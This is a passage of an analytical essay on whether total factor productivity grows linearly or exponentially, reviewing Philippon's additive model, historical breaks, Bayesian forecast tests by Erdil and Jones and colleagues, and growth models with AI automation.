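If every person has some chance of having an idea, M is proportional to population. A larger population also means larger markets, which make more ideas worth developing. The steps should then grow at least as fast as the population. The American population more than doubled between 1947 and 2019, yet the steps stayed about the same size.

Philippon replies that every growth model has this problem, and that it is largely separate from the choice between additive and exponential growth. He also mentions a possible solution that draws on work by Charles Jones. Suppose each idea is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are rare, and only the best idea so far matters. With an average draw of 1, the best of 1,000 draws is about 7.5 on average, and the best of 2,000 is about 8.2. Going from one million draws to two million also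 adds about 0.7. Every doubling adds about the same amount, so a research effort that grows exponentially produces linear growth in technology.

This would explain why the large increase in researchers has not made the steps larger. It also makes the additive forecast less secure, because the size of each step would depend on how fast the number of draws grows. If the number of researchers stopped rising, each doubling of past draws would take longer than the last, and the steps would shrink. The constant steps of the past would then have resulted from exponential growth in research, which cannot continue forever if all researchers are human.

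### If electricity had come 20 years earlier

Philippon argues against exponential growth with a thought experiment about electricity. American TFP began to rise much faster around 1930, which he attributes to the large-scale use of electric power and related inventions. He asks how much richer Americans would be today if this acceleration had begun in 1910 instead.

In the multiplicative model, growth would have been 3.3% instead of 1% for 20 years. This would have left TFP 58% higher than with 1% growth, and the percentage gain would have lasted until today. With the additional capital, output per hour would be twice as high, a gain of more than $20 trillion a year. Philippon calls this result "wildly implausible". In the additive model, with TFP set to 1 in 1890, the yearly step would have been 0.057 instead of 0.017 for those 20 years. This adds 0.8 to a level of about 8, so TFP would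 be 10% higher and output about 15% higher.

Many readers will share this intuition, but nobody has observed a history in which the leading economy got electricity 20 years early. The size of the effect also depends on how long the boom lasts. Philippon gives the exponential economy 20 extra years of fast growth and takes none away later. A believer in exponential growth could answer that electricity caused a temporary boom, which would have ended earlier if it had begun earlier. Growth would have been 3.3% for the same number of years in both histories, and TFP would be the same once both booms were over. The multiplicative model would then imply no gain today, compared with 10% in the additive model. This reading also fits the growth rates better, since American TFP growth has fallen back to about 1%.

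The experiment is more useful as a test of how strongly ideas build on earlier ideas. Suppose a lucky discovery adds 0.1 to TFP when its level is 1, and research effort is the same with or without it. If φ = 1, the discovery makes all later research more productive, and the gain grows to 0.8 by the time TFP would otherwise have reached 8. If φ = 0, the gain is still 0.1 at that point.

But exponential growth does not require such strong spillovers. In Jones's model, it can continue with φ = 0 as long as research effort keeps rising, and the lucky discovery still adds only 0.1. So if it seems absurd that an early start with electricity could double today's output, that is a reason to reject Romer's model but not Jones's.

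## Three breaks since 1650 and what they imply for the next one

TFP cannot have risen by today's steps for very long. If we extend the post-war American line backwards from 1947, it reaches zero in 1906, but TFP can't have been zero then because American workers were producing output. Even the smaller steps of 1890 to 1933 would put TFP at zero in 1831, so Philippon concludes that the step must have changed earlier. He describes TFP over the last four centuries as a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, with breaks near 1650, 1830 and 1930.

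The breaks matter for forecasts too, because growth rates fall towards zero only if the step never jumps again.

### British income as a substitute for TFP

Philippon's TFP data start in 1890. For earlier centuries he uses income per person in Britain, which he takes to have been the technological leader before 1914. With a capital share of one third, income per person y is proportional to A^1.5 in the long run, so A is proportional to

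y^(2/3)

If income doubles, this proxy for TFP rises by 59%.

Philippon calls the assumptions behind this proxy "heroic". One is that hours of work per person stay constant. If everyone works 10% more, the proxy rises by almost 7%, even if technology hasn't improved.

The formula also leaves out land. The Black Death of 1348 killed nearly half the English population, which left the survivors with more land each. Crafts and Mills (2016) estimate in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* that the plague permanently raised income per person by 36%. The proxy would record this as a 23% improvement in technology within four years. Leaving out land had the opposite effect around Philippon's first break, three centuries later. Rapid population growth in the eighteenth century held down incomes and hid some of the progress in technology.

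### How large the breaks were

Philippon published two sets of estimates, one in 2022 and one in 2023. The table gives the yearly step in each era.

| Era | 2022 version (1890 = 1) | 2023 version (1930 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.00105 |
| Britain, from 1830 | 0.0058 | 0.0046 |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 | – |
| United States, after the break | 0.057 | 0.0418 |

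He gives most of these in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The British step roughly quadruples in both versions, from 14 to 58 basis points in the first and from 10.5 to 46 in the second.

The size of the 1930 break differs between the two versions. The step rises by a factor of 3.4 in the 2022 version, from 0.017 to 0.057, but by a factor of nine in the 2023 version, from 46 to 418 basis points. The main reason is that the 2022 version uses American data on both sides of the break, while in the 2023 version Philippon joins British data before 1930 to American data after it. American TFP was already growing faster before the break, with a step of about 97 basis points relative to its 1930 level. This was twice the British step, so changing countries doubles the size of the jump. Philippon switches in 1930 because the United States overtook Britain in income per person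 in 1910, but in TFP only in the late 1930s. This is a reasonable way to follow the leading country, but the part of the jump that comes from switching countries isn't evidence of a change in technology.

The 2022 version also seems to understate the later American step. Starting from 1.75 in 1933, annual steps of 0.057 would bring TFP to 6.7 in 2019, but Philippon puts it at about 8. Reaching 8 requires steps of 0.073, which is also the value of 418 basis points in 1890 units. Jones and colleagues later estimated that the American step rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 between the 1930s and 1950. The step therefore probably grew about fourfold.

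A statistical test for breaks at unknown dates finds just one in the American steps, and the best estimate of its date is 1933. Philippon warns that the date could be anywhere from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War.

### Other evidence on the British breaks

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from wages and population, which avoids the problem with land. Between 1300 and 1630 the population halved and then recovered, while wages rose and then fell back almost exactly to where they had started, as we would expect if productivity had not changed. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than they had been earlier at the same population, so productivity must have risen.

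Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of growth to about 1600, half a century before Philippon's first break, although their simplest model gives a 40% chance that it came in 1640 or later. They kept that date in the version that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025. In their full model, productivity grows by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

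This makes the nineteenth-century break smaller than Philippon's, partly because land became less important in production as coal and steam engines replaced horses, firewood and human muscle, which all needed land. When Bouscasse and colleagues leave out both this change and the growth of capital, productivity growth jumps from 4% to 19% per decade. Philippon's proxy also leaves out the change in land, so it probably exaggerates the 1830 break.

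Crafts and Mills found breaks in British income per person at 1663, 1707 and 1822, though they chose the dates by eye. Growth was 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. Their first and last breaks are close to Philippon's, but he finds no break at 1707, when growth slowed sharply. Their figures, converted into his proxy, give steps of about 25 basis points before 1707 and 10 afterwards, instead of a steady 14. The faster growth that began in 1663 seems to have ended within about 50 years.

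We also can't tell from the British data whether growth within each era was linear. From 1650 to 1830 the proxy rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and an exponential curve between those points is never more than about 3% below the straight line. For 1830 to 1914 the largest gap is about 4%. Errors in historical income figures could easily be larger than these gaps. Philippon finds that additive and multiplicative forecasts do about equally well in many countries before 1914. The clearest exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, which grew quickly and for which the multiplicative forecasts were very poor. The evidence for linear growth therefore still comes mostly from the twentieth century.

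### The search for a technology behind each break

Philippon attributes the breaks to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that change production across most of the economy. The case is strongest for 1930. Inventors had developed electric power and the combustion engine decades earlier, but large-scale use came later. Philippon cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who called 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive years in American history. He also follows Robert Gordon, who attributes the delay to the many further inventions that were needed, such as better aircraft and machines that ran on electricity.

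The link is weaker for 1830. Philippon connects this date with the second industrial revolution, but he includes electric light and the combustion engine in that revolution, and both came decades later. Railways fit the date better. The first industrial revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760, has no corresponding break.

No obvious technology explains the 1650 break. Philippon suggests that people may have worked longer hours, that cottage industries spread through the countryside and that England, unlike France, avoided food crises between 1650 and 1725. If longer hours explain the break, it reflects a flaw in the proxy and has little to do with technology. Bouscasse and colleagues' results suggest that productivity did rise, but most of the causes they consider, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and foreign trade, are not technologies. Printing is a technology,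 but it had been spreading across Europe since 1450.

There is no break for computers either. When Jones and colleagues allowed for two breaks in American TFP between 1890 and 2022, they found a clear one in the 1930s but little evidence of a second. Their method requires every era to last at least 20 years, so it could not have found a break after about 2002.

Philippon speculates that the effects of electricity were fading by the late 1970s and that information technology brought the recovery in the late 1980s. If so, the steps have stayed constant only because a new technology replaced an old one in time. The British slowdown of 1707 fits this idea, since no comparable technology arrived for over a century afterward. If the idea is right, the additive forecast is less secure, because the economy needs new general-purpose technologies just to keep its steps from shrinking.

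### A small chance of a new step each year

Philippon combines the straight lines and the breaks in a hybrid model. In most years the step b stays the same. With a small probability p, a new era begins and the step becomes a fraction ξ of the current level of TFP:

new b = ξ A

The model is purely additive when p is 0 and multiplicative when p is 1, since a p of 1 makes the step a new fraction of the current level every year. The 2022 paper puts p at 0.5% to 1% a year, and it puts ξ at 0.35% for the 1650 break, 0.82% for 1830 and 3.26% for 1930.

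Philippon does not work out how fast TFP grows in this model in the long run, but it takes only a few lines. Let M be the expected level of TFP and B the expected step. M rises by B each year:

dM/dt = B

Each year a share p of all possible histories replaces its old step with a new one, which on average is ξM:

dB/dt = p (ξ M − B)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

d²M/dt² + p dM/dt − p ξ M = 0

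If M grows at a constant rate r, this becomes

r² + p r − p ξ = 0

One root is negative and its effect dies out. The positive root is

r = [−p + √(p² + 4pξ)] / 2

The three values of ξ average 1.48%. Expected TFP then grows by 0.64% a year if p is 0.5% and by 0.81% if p is 1%. With the values of ξ from the 2023 version, the range is about 0.8% to 1%. In a typical history, TFP grows somewhat more slowly than the average, by about 0.5% to 0.7% a year with the 2022 values, because a few histories with unusually fast growth raise the average.

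So growth can be additive within each era and exponential across many eras. The table starts from an American TFP level of 8 and a step of 0.07, roughly the values in 2019.

| Years later | No more breaks | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 18.4 |
| 300 | 29 | 62 | 94 |

The possibility of a break makes almost no difference to a ten-year forecast, so an additive forecast can be more accurate in nearly every ten-year comparison even if growth is exponential over a thousand years.

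The long-run rate is very uncertain, since three breaks in about 420 years are compatible with any p from roughly 0.15% to 2%. It also depends on an assumption that three breaks are too few to test. Philippon makes the new step proportional to the level of TFP so that the model includes exponential growth as a special case. If each break instead made the old step four times as large, as roughly happened in 1830 and 1930, the expected step would grow by 3p a year, which is 1.5% to 3%. This version can't explain 1650, when the step rose from zero, but it fits the other two breaks about as well as Philippon's does.

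Philippon offers a reason for the link with the level of TFP. Most inventions add to TFP without improving what already exists, but a general-purpose technology may improve a large share of existing technologies at once. Electric motors, for example, could make many kinds of machine more productive. The gain would then be larger in an economy with more technologies to improve.

### Crawford's objection

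Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, found the evidence for linear growth in the twentieth century compelling, but he thought the paper left open the most interesting question, how often breaks occur and how large they are. The hybrid model holds p constant and does not explain what determines ξ. Yet world output seems to have grown faster than exponentially over thousands of years, as in Roodman's long-run fit. Linear growth between breaks could produce that pattern only if the breaks became larger and more frequent over time.

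The three breaks fit this pattern. The first and second are 180 years apart, the second and third are 100 years apart, and ξ rises each time. But three random values would come in increasing order one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The long period before 1650 is a bigger problem for the model. British income figures start in 1252, and Philippon sees almost no growth in them until the seventeenth century. If p had always been 1%, the chance of no break in those four centuries would be about 2%, although it would be 14% if p were 0.5%. Crawford is right that the model is incomplete. It describes breaks after the fact, and it would need a theory of what makes them more likely before it could predict any.

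He also asks whether the next general-purpose technology is late, and why computers did not cause a break. In the hybrid model, a break is never late, because its probability does not depend on the time since the last one. At Philippon's values of p, the chance of no break from 1930 to 2026 is between 38% and 62%.

In the model, computers could also have been important without leaving a visible break. Around 1990, the American step was about 1.2% of the level of TFP. A computer revolution with a ξ of 1.2% would have been larger than the 1830 revolution by Philippon's measure, but it would have left the step unchanged.

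### AI as a fourth break

Philippon hardly mentions AI in his 2022 paper, though he writes that exponential growth in services seems all but impossible "short of a true AI revolution". AI has no special role in his model, because the chance of a break is the same whatever people have just invented. If that chance, p, is 0.5% to 1% a year, the chance of at least one break between 2026 and 2050 is 11% to 21%. Anyone who thinks AI is a general-purpose technology has a reason to choose a higher figure, but would need to support it with evidence about AI.

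The historical values of ξ suggest roughly what a fourth break might do. American TFP is now about 8 and rises by about 0.07 a year, a growth rate of 0.9%.

| If the break resembled that of | New yearly step | TFP growth at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.028 | 0.35% |
| 1830 | 0.066 | 0.82% |
| 1930 | 0.26 | 3.26% |

Of the three breaks, only a repeat of 1930 would raise the step. Growth in income per person would rise to about 4.7% a year once capital had caught up, then decline, halving after about 31 years. Explosive growth would require a much larger ξ than that of any of the three breaks.

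A break of that size should be visible within about three years, because it would add 0.19 to the yearly change in American TFP, which has varied by about 0.11 around its average since the war. Smaller breaks take much longer to notice. Philippon estimates that a forecaster in 1830 would not have recognised the British break until about 1850. The absence of a break in current TFP data is only weak evidence that AI will not cause one, since electricity took decades to have its full effect.

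In the first two rows of the table, a technological revolution makes progress slower, which is a flaw in the model. It happens because each new step replaces the old one. If each break instead adds to the existing step, the long-run growth rate is √(pξ), where ξ is now the increase in the step divided by the level of TFP. The average ξ over the three breaks is about 1.1%. At Philippon's values of p, this gives growth of 0.7% to 1.0% a year, about the same as before.

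The two versions differ greatly, however, if AI makes breaks much more frequent. With one break every year, expected TFP grows by about 1.5% a year if new steps replace old ones and by about 10% if the steps accumulate. Three breaks in four centuries are too few to show which version is right.

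## 2022 to 2026: likelihood ratios and Bayesian tests

In 2022 Philippon reported that the additive model makes smaller forecast errors than the multiplicative one, but he did not report how much more probable the data are under the additive model. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, objected to this omission within weeks and calculated the likelihood ratios.

Erdil wanted the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other. Bayes' rule then gives the change in opinion:

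odds after seeing the data = likelihood ratio × odds before

If the likelihood ratio is 50 to 1 in favour of additive growth, someone who thought the two models equally probable should now be 98% confident in additive growth, and someone who gave it a 10% probability should be 85% confident.

Erdil's results vary enormously with the data and with what the models can do:

| Data | Volatility in both models | Likelihood ratio |
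|---|---|---|
| American TFP since 1954 | Constant | About 50 to 1 for additive |
| American TFP since 1954 | Can change steadily over time | 1.56 to 1 for additive |
| British income-based proxy, from the 1200s | Differs between four eras | 3,742 to 1 for multiplicative |

With constant volatility, each model has two parameters, one for the trend and one for the size of the random shocks around it. Erdil then added a third parameter to both models that lets the size of the shocks change over time, and most of the evidence for additive growth disappeared. A likelihood ratio of 1.56 raises a probability of 50% to 61%, or 10% to 15%. Lukas Finnveden, commenting in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* (2022), concluded that the linear model's better fit to recent data is "more about the error-model than the growth-model".

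### How noise can decide a contest about trends

The multiplicative model assumes both that TFP rises by a constant percentage and that the yearly shocks are a constant percentage of TFP. In the additive model, the shocks have a constant absolute size, which fits the decline in volatility that Philippon pointed out. This fit raises the additive model's likelihood even if its trend is wrong.

That credit can be large. Suppose TFP doubles over 65 years while the shocks keep the same absolute size, so they halve as a percentage of TFP. A model with constant percentage shocks can only fit an intermediate shock size, which is too small at first and too large later. This lowers its likelihood by about 4% per year, or a factor of 13 over the 65 years, even if the model has the trend exactly right.

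The shape of the trend matters much less in such a short series. Erdil put American TFP growth since 1955 at about 0.7% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At that pace TFP rises from 1 to about 1.57 in 65 years, and an exponential falls at most about 0.03 below a straight line between the same end points. Random shocks of 1.1% a year, if their effects last, typically move TFP by about 6% in half that time, so it is not surprising that Erdil found almost no evidence either way once the noise was removed from the comparison.

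But someone who believes growth is exponential can accept that shocks have become smaller and still forecast the same trend. The ratio of 1.56 is more relevant for predicting incomes in 2100.

The British ratio needs the same caution. Each model has 11 parameters here: three break dates, four trends and four volatilities. But within each era, the shocks still grow with TFP in one model and not in the other, so this difference in noise may again explain part of the result. A ratio of 3,742 over nearly eight centuries is also an advantage of only about 1% a year. Erdil warned against taking the figure at face value, because with a ratio this large, the main worry is a programming mistake or a failure to find the best fit. He still thought the historical data did not support Philippon's linear model.

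Erdil also simulated 133 years of exponential growth with random shocks, and fitted a single exponential and a straight line with one break to the result. The broken line, which has four free parameters to the exponential's two, consistently fitted better even though the simulated growth was exponential. The good fit of two straight lines to American TFP since 1890 is therefore weak evidence of linear growth on its own.

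### Ten-year forecasts with drifting trends

In February 2026 Jones and colleagues published a much more elaborate test. They used American TFP from 1890 to 2022, set to 1 in 1890, and left out 1942 to 1946. In both models the trend can drift a little every year:

Additive: A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + shock, with b(t) = b(t−1) + drift

Multiplicative: A(t) = A(t−1) × (1 + g(t)) × e^shock, with g(t) = g(t−1) + drift

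The estimated shocks have a standard deviation of 0.069 in the additive model and 3.2% in the multiplicative one. The drift is much smaller, at 0.005 and 0.1 percentage points.

Nobody observes the trend directly, so they estimate it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a slowly moving signal from noise. For the additive model, it amounts to the learning rule from Philippon's rolling forecasts, with K in place of the smoothing parameter ζ. He chose ζ himself, whereas K follows from the data. If q is the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the shocks, K settles at

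K = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2

The estimates above give a K of about 0.07 for the additive model and 0.03 for the multiplicative one, so the multiplicative model adjusts to new data more slowly. The observations behind its growth rate are about 31 years old on average, compared with 13 years for the additive model's step. These figures are rough because the drift in the growth rate is hard to estimate.

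For each year, the researchers simulate the range of levels that TFP might reach ten years later, using only the TFP figures available by then to estimate the trend. They score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability density at the level that TFP actually reached. If the range is a bell curve with standard deviation s and the forecast misses by e, the score is, apart from a constant,

−ln s − e²/(2s²)

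A narrow range gets a high score when the outcome is near its centre and a very low score when the outcome is far from it. The log Bayes factor is the sum of the additive model's scores minus the sum of the multiplicative model's.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics would turn this number directly into odds. Jones and colleagues think that would be overconfident, because it assumes that one of the two models is exactly right and that the shocks follow a normal distribution. Noisy data can easily produce a difference of three points, which would already mean odds of 20 to 1. They therefore use a method by Del Negro and colleagues that shrinks the log Bayes factor, in this case to a quarter:

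odds after the data = odds before × e^(0.25 × log Bayes factor)

The Bayesian test starts with a weight of 0.9 on the multiplicative model and 0.1 on the additive one. The additive model's weight stays around 0.1 until the 1970s, then rises close to 1 and remains there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The data before 1960 are inconclusive because growth was slow before the First World War and because of the break around 1930.

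A simpler test is to compare only the central forecasts with actual TFP, ignoring the width of the forecast ranges. For forecasts ten years ahead, the mean squared error is 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the multiplicative one. These correspond to typical errors of 0.26 and 0.40, over a period in which TFP rose from 1 to about 8.

### Do the new tests answer Erdil?

Jones and colleagues do not mention Erdil, and their main test is open to the same objection. At a TFP level of 8, a 3.2% shock is 0.26, almost four times the additive model's 0.069. Over ten years, the shocks accumulate to about 0.81 in the multiplicative model and 0.22 in the additive one. If both models predict the same level and miss by 0.22, the additive model still scores about 0.8 points more, only because its range is narrower. This advantage is smaller at lower levels of TFP, but over several decades it could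 account for much of the additive model's overall advantage.

Their robustness checks address this fairly well. In one, the size of the shocks can change up to three times in each model, so the multiplicative model can narrow its forecast range when growth becomes steadier. Smaller shocks also make its filter update its estimates faster. The additive model's weight still ends up near 1. The comparison of central forecasts, which doesn't depend directly on the width of the range, also favors the additive model.

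Another check replaces the drifting trends with constant ones that can break at unknown dates. The additive model does better when both models have two breaks, and even when it has one break and the multiplicative model has two, so its advantage doesn't come from having more free parameters. But this check also assumes that shocks have a constant size, so the multiplicative model again predicts too wide a range for recent decades.

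The result also holds for forecast horizons of 5 and 15 years, in a version where the trends tend to return to a long-run average, and when the researchers re-estimate the size of the shocks each year from past data alone. Noise is therefore unlikely to fully explain the additive model's success since 1890. None of these checks covers Britain before 1890, where Erdil's calculation favours exponential growth.

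### One year ahead or ten

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the forecast horizon. Erdil's likelihoods measure how well each model predicts TFP one year ahead. Philippon had compared several horizons in June 2023, using shocks of constant absolute size in both models so that neither gained an advantage from steadier growth. The additive model ended with a probability of 1 at every horizon except one year, whatever the starting odds.

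This fits Erdil's finding. At 2% growth, compounding raises TFP by 0.02 percentage points more than linear growth does over one year, and by 2.1 points more over ten. The series that Philippon uses also has faster postwar TFP growth, at 1.36% a year, about twice the rate in Erdil's, so the gap between the exponential and linear curves is nearly four times as large after the same number of years.

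The one-year comparison is the ordinary likelihood ratio and already uses all the data, because the probability of a whole series is the probability of the first year's figure, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Looking ten years ahead adds no observations, so it would be wrong to treat the one-year result as the weakest of several tests.

The longer horizon is useful because both models are simplifications, and a simplified model can describe yearly changes well but extrapolate badly. Ten-year scores penalise bad extrapolation. The weight near 1 strongly supports using the additive model to forecast TFP ten years ahead, but it is not the probability that TFP growth is truly linear.

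### Overlapping decades

Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years, so adding up the forecasts' scores counts one unusual year about ten times. Shrinking the log Bayes factor to a quarter of its value partly offsets this, although that was not the reason for shrinking it. The table shows how much the shrinkage matters for someone who starts with a 10% weight on the additive model.

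| Log Bayes factor | No shrinkage | Factor of 0.25 | Factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | above 99% | 58% | 23% |
| 20 | above 99% | 94% | 45% |
| 30 | above 99% | above 99% | 69% |

With a factor of 0.25, the log Bayes factor must be at least about 20 to give a weight near 1. With a factor of 0.1, which would roughly correct for counting everything ten times, the same evidence gives a weight of about a half. That is still a large increase from 10%, but a reader who began with a strong belief in exponential growth could reasonably keep some of it.

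In 2023 Philippon accounted for the overlap by scoring all the forecasts jointly, which allows for correlation between their errors. The additive model still scored far better, so the overlap alone probably does not explain the result. But his calculation treats the estimated trends as known exactly, which again makes the probabilities too extreme.

### Curves between a line and an exponential

All of these tests compare only two models, so they can strongly favor the additive model even when productivity actually follows one of the gentler curves that Jones and colleagues concede they could not reject.

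On the path for φ = 0.5 and constant research effort, TFP equals (1 + 0.01t)², so it is 2.25 after 50 years and 2.56 after 60. If both forecasters know the trend at year 50 exactly, the additive forecast for year 60 is 2.55 and the multiplicative one is 2.57, so neither has an advantage. If instead the additive trend estimate is 13 years out of date and the multiplicative one 31 years, as the filter estimates imply, the forecasts are about 2.52 and 2.66. The additive model's error is then little more than a third of the multiplicative model's, although TFP is growing along a curve halfway between the two models.

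Philippon's post-war regressions put φ close to zero, which makes a curve as steep as this one unlikely for the United States but does not rule out gentler ones. The difference between linear and curved growth is modest over the next century. Starting from growth of 0.9% a year, TFP would reach 1.9 times its present level with linear growth, 2.1 times with φ = 0.5 and 2.5 times with exponential growth.

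### What professional forecasters expect

Jones and colleagues also looked at professional forecasters' predictions. Their argument borrows from Milton Friedman, who pointed out that expert billiard players make the right shots without solving equations. Theorists may choose exponential growth because it is convenient, but forecasters have a reason to use whatever predicts well.

The researchers took ten-year forecasts of output per hour made between 1992 and 2022 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, and converted them into forecasts of TFP. They did the same with projections by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. Then they calculated which model would have been more likely to produce these forecasts. For the survey, the additive model's weight comes close to 1. For the Council, it rises almost as high but falls again with the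 unusually optimistic projections of 2017 to 2021. The additive model also predicted actual TFP better than either group did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ten-year forecast barely distinguishes linear from exponential growth. At 1% a year, TFP rises by 10% over a decade without compounding and by 10.5% with it. Forecasters who believed in exponential growth but took their growth rate from the recent past would have given almost the same numbers as the additive model. The comparison mainly shows that the forecasters did not rely on the fast growth of the early post-war decades, which still raises the multiplicative model's forecasts because its filter adjusts slowly.

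Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, found direct evidence that forecasters follow the recent past by comparing three decades of the survey with later productivity growth. From 1992 to 1998 the median forecast stayed at 1.5% a year, but actual growth over the following decade was 2.1 to 2.7%. The low forecasts were partly excusable, because official figures in early 1997 put growth over the previous ten years at only 0.7%, and later revisions raised that figure a great deal. By 2004 the forecast had risen to 2.5%, just as the boom was ending, and growth then fell to 1.3%. By 2023 the forecast had also fallen to 1.3%.

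If forecasters had expected TFP to rise by a constant amount each year, their forecasts for growth in output per hour should have declined slowly, from about 1.6% in 1992 to 1.2% in 2022. Instead, the forecasts rose by a percentage point and then fell back. Kishor's explanation, that forecasters track recent data and miss turning points, fits this pattern better than a shared belief in additive growth.

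The forecasts have since moved further from the additive model. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years is 1.8% a year, up from 1.6% in the survey one year earlier. If capital keeps pace with output, growth of 1.8% requires TFP to rise in steps about 50% larger than the recent ones. Given the forecasters' record at turning points, their forecast is weak evidence that the steps will get larger.

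### Exceptions and a narrower claim

Jones and colleagues also ran the test outside the United States, on the 23 countries in the Bergeaud data from 1950 onwards. The median log Bayes factor turns positive by the late 1970s. In the median country, the additive model's typical ten-year error is 56% of the multiplicative model's, compared with 57% in the United States.

The one exception is Ireland in the February text but Greece in the table of errors, which may be a simple slip. The ratio is 0.58 for Ireland and 1.59 for Greece, and the two countries are adjacent in the table, so someone may have swapped the figures. Ireland is more likely to be the exception, because its GDP is known to be a poor guide to national income and Philippon's 2023 test found no clear winner there. The result for China remains undecided because a break around 1980 hides the shape of its curve, much as the American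 break did in Solow's data.

When the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in July 2026, Jones and colleagues limited their strong claim to the United States and called growth there "conditionally additive". This means that the expected size of the next increase in TFP, given what we know today, does not rise in proportion to TFP. The size of the increases can still change, as it did in the 1930s. They now describe professional forecasts, like the international data, only as "consistent with" the additive model, though still not with the exponential one. The narrower claim is easier to defend, given how much catch-up growth can distort the evidence from other countries.

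### Tests on income and research

Other researchers have tested income per person, which is easier to measure than TFP. *Real GDP per capita in developed countries* (Kitov, 2008) looked at yearly gains in 19 OECD countries from 1950 to 2004. The gains barely grew in the United States, Japan, France, Italy and Spain, but grew more clearly in Britain, Australia and Canada.

Lange and colleagues estimated how fast the yearly gain in income grows. The gain grows by 0% a year if income follows a straight line, and as fast as income does if income is exponential. For 1960 to 2013, the best estimate was exactly zero in 11 of 18 countries. When they left out the years after 2007 because of the financial crisis, it was zero in only four. Britain's estimate rose from 0.25% to 3.2%, which is at least as fast as exponential growth would require. Because the estimates change so much when six years of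 data are removed, they can't settle whether growth in any single country is linear or exponential.

Excluding the crisis years raises the American estimate from zero to 0.74% a year. This is close to what linear growth in TFP implies, even though it seems to reject linear growth in income. When TFP is linear, the yearly gain in income is proportional to A^0.43 and should have grown by about 0.6% a year between 1960 and 2007. Exponential growth would have required about 2%.

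Other tests use data on research to find out how strongly new ideas depend on old ones. In *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, Kruse-Andersen (2023) looked for a stable long-run relationship between productivity and research in the United States from 1953 to 2018, even though each drifts over time. The results count against models like Romer's, in which a constant research effort sustains exponential growth. They support models like Charles Jones's and suggest that innovations become harder to achieve as technology advances. *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, which tries to avoid several statistical problems in earlier studies, also finds strong evidence for Jones's type of model.

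These results do not favour constant steps in particular, because Jones's model also allows exponential growth while research effort keeps rising. Kruse-Andersen expects the slowdown in American productivity growth to continue for decades. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (2017), put long-run growth in output per worker between zero and 1.1% a year. That range includes both slow exponential growth and the additive model, in which the growth rate approaches zero.

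## 2023 to 2026: constant steps in an economy run by AI

All of these tests use data from economies where people did most of the work and nearly all of the research. If AI takes over production, constant TFP steps no longer imply slowing growth, and if it takes over research, the steps may not stay constant.

Two surveys cover most of the relevant models. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) weighs three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) sorts the models by whether machines replace people in production, in research or in both. The models assume either steady percentage growth in technology or some version of Jones's idea production function, but constant steps are easy to put into them. The table shows the results for φ = 0, the value at which existing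 technology neither helps nor hinders research.

| Who does what | Technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| People are essential in production and research | TFP rises in constant steps | Slows down, never explosive |
| Machines do all the production, people do the research | TFP rises in constant steps | Rises every year but stays finite, unless land holds it back |
| Machines do the production and the research | TFP steps grow with the capital stock | Infinite at a finite date |
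| Software does software research on a fixed stock of chips | Software efficiency feeds back on itself | Software explodes only if λ is above 1 |

The examples below use a TFP step of 0.9% of the starting level, roughly the current American figure.

### People remain essential

Suppose AI becomes very useful, but every company and every laboratory still needs people for part of its work. The production function is then still Y = A K^α L^(1−α), and output grows by

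b/A + α (s Y/K − δ) + (1−α) × growth of L

The first term is 0.9% and falling, and the number of workers grows slowly or not at all, so only investment could raise growth much. With a capital share of 0.3, output of 0.33 per unit of capital and 5% depreciation, an economy that invested everything it produced would grow by about 9% in the first year, so no saving rate could raise growth to 30%. Growth would slow after the first year because each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

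One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments seems to contradict this, because it describes explosive growth even though people remain essential. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks almost for free, and the remaining 10% still need people. All workers move to those remaining tasks, so each one gets ten times as many workers. Output also rises because the automated tasks no longer limit it. If a 1% change in the relative cost of two tasks shifts their relative use by 0.5%, the two effects together raise output a hundredfold. If this happened over about 18 years, growth would average 30% a year.

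But nearly all of that gain would count as TFP growth, because the economy would get far more output from the same workers. At 0.9% of today's level per year, a hundredfold rise in TFP would take 11,000 years, so anyone who expects constant steps to continue is assuming no such burst of automation. The historical trend gives some support for this assumption because it includes past automation. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek describe, automating a task has the same effect as making workers more productive. Still, a trend that includes tractors and spreadsheets is limited evidence about machines that could do 90% of all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument from a burst of automation the weakest of their three, mainly because the change could take many decades.

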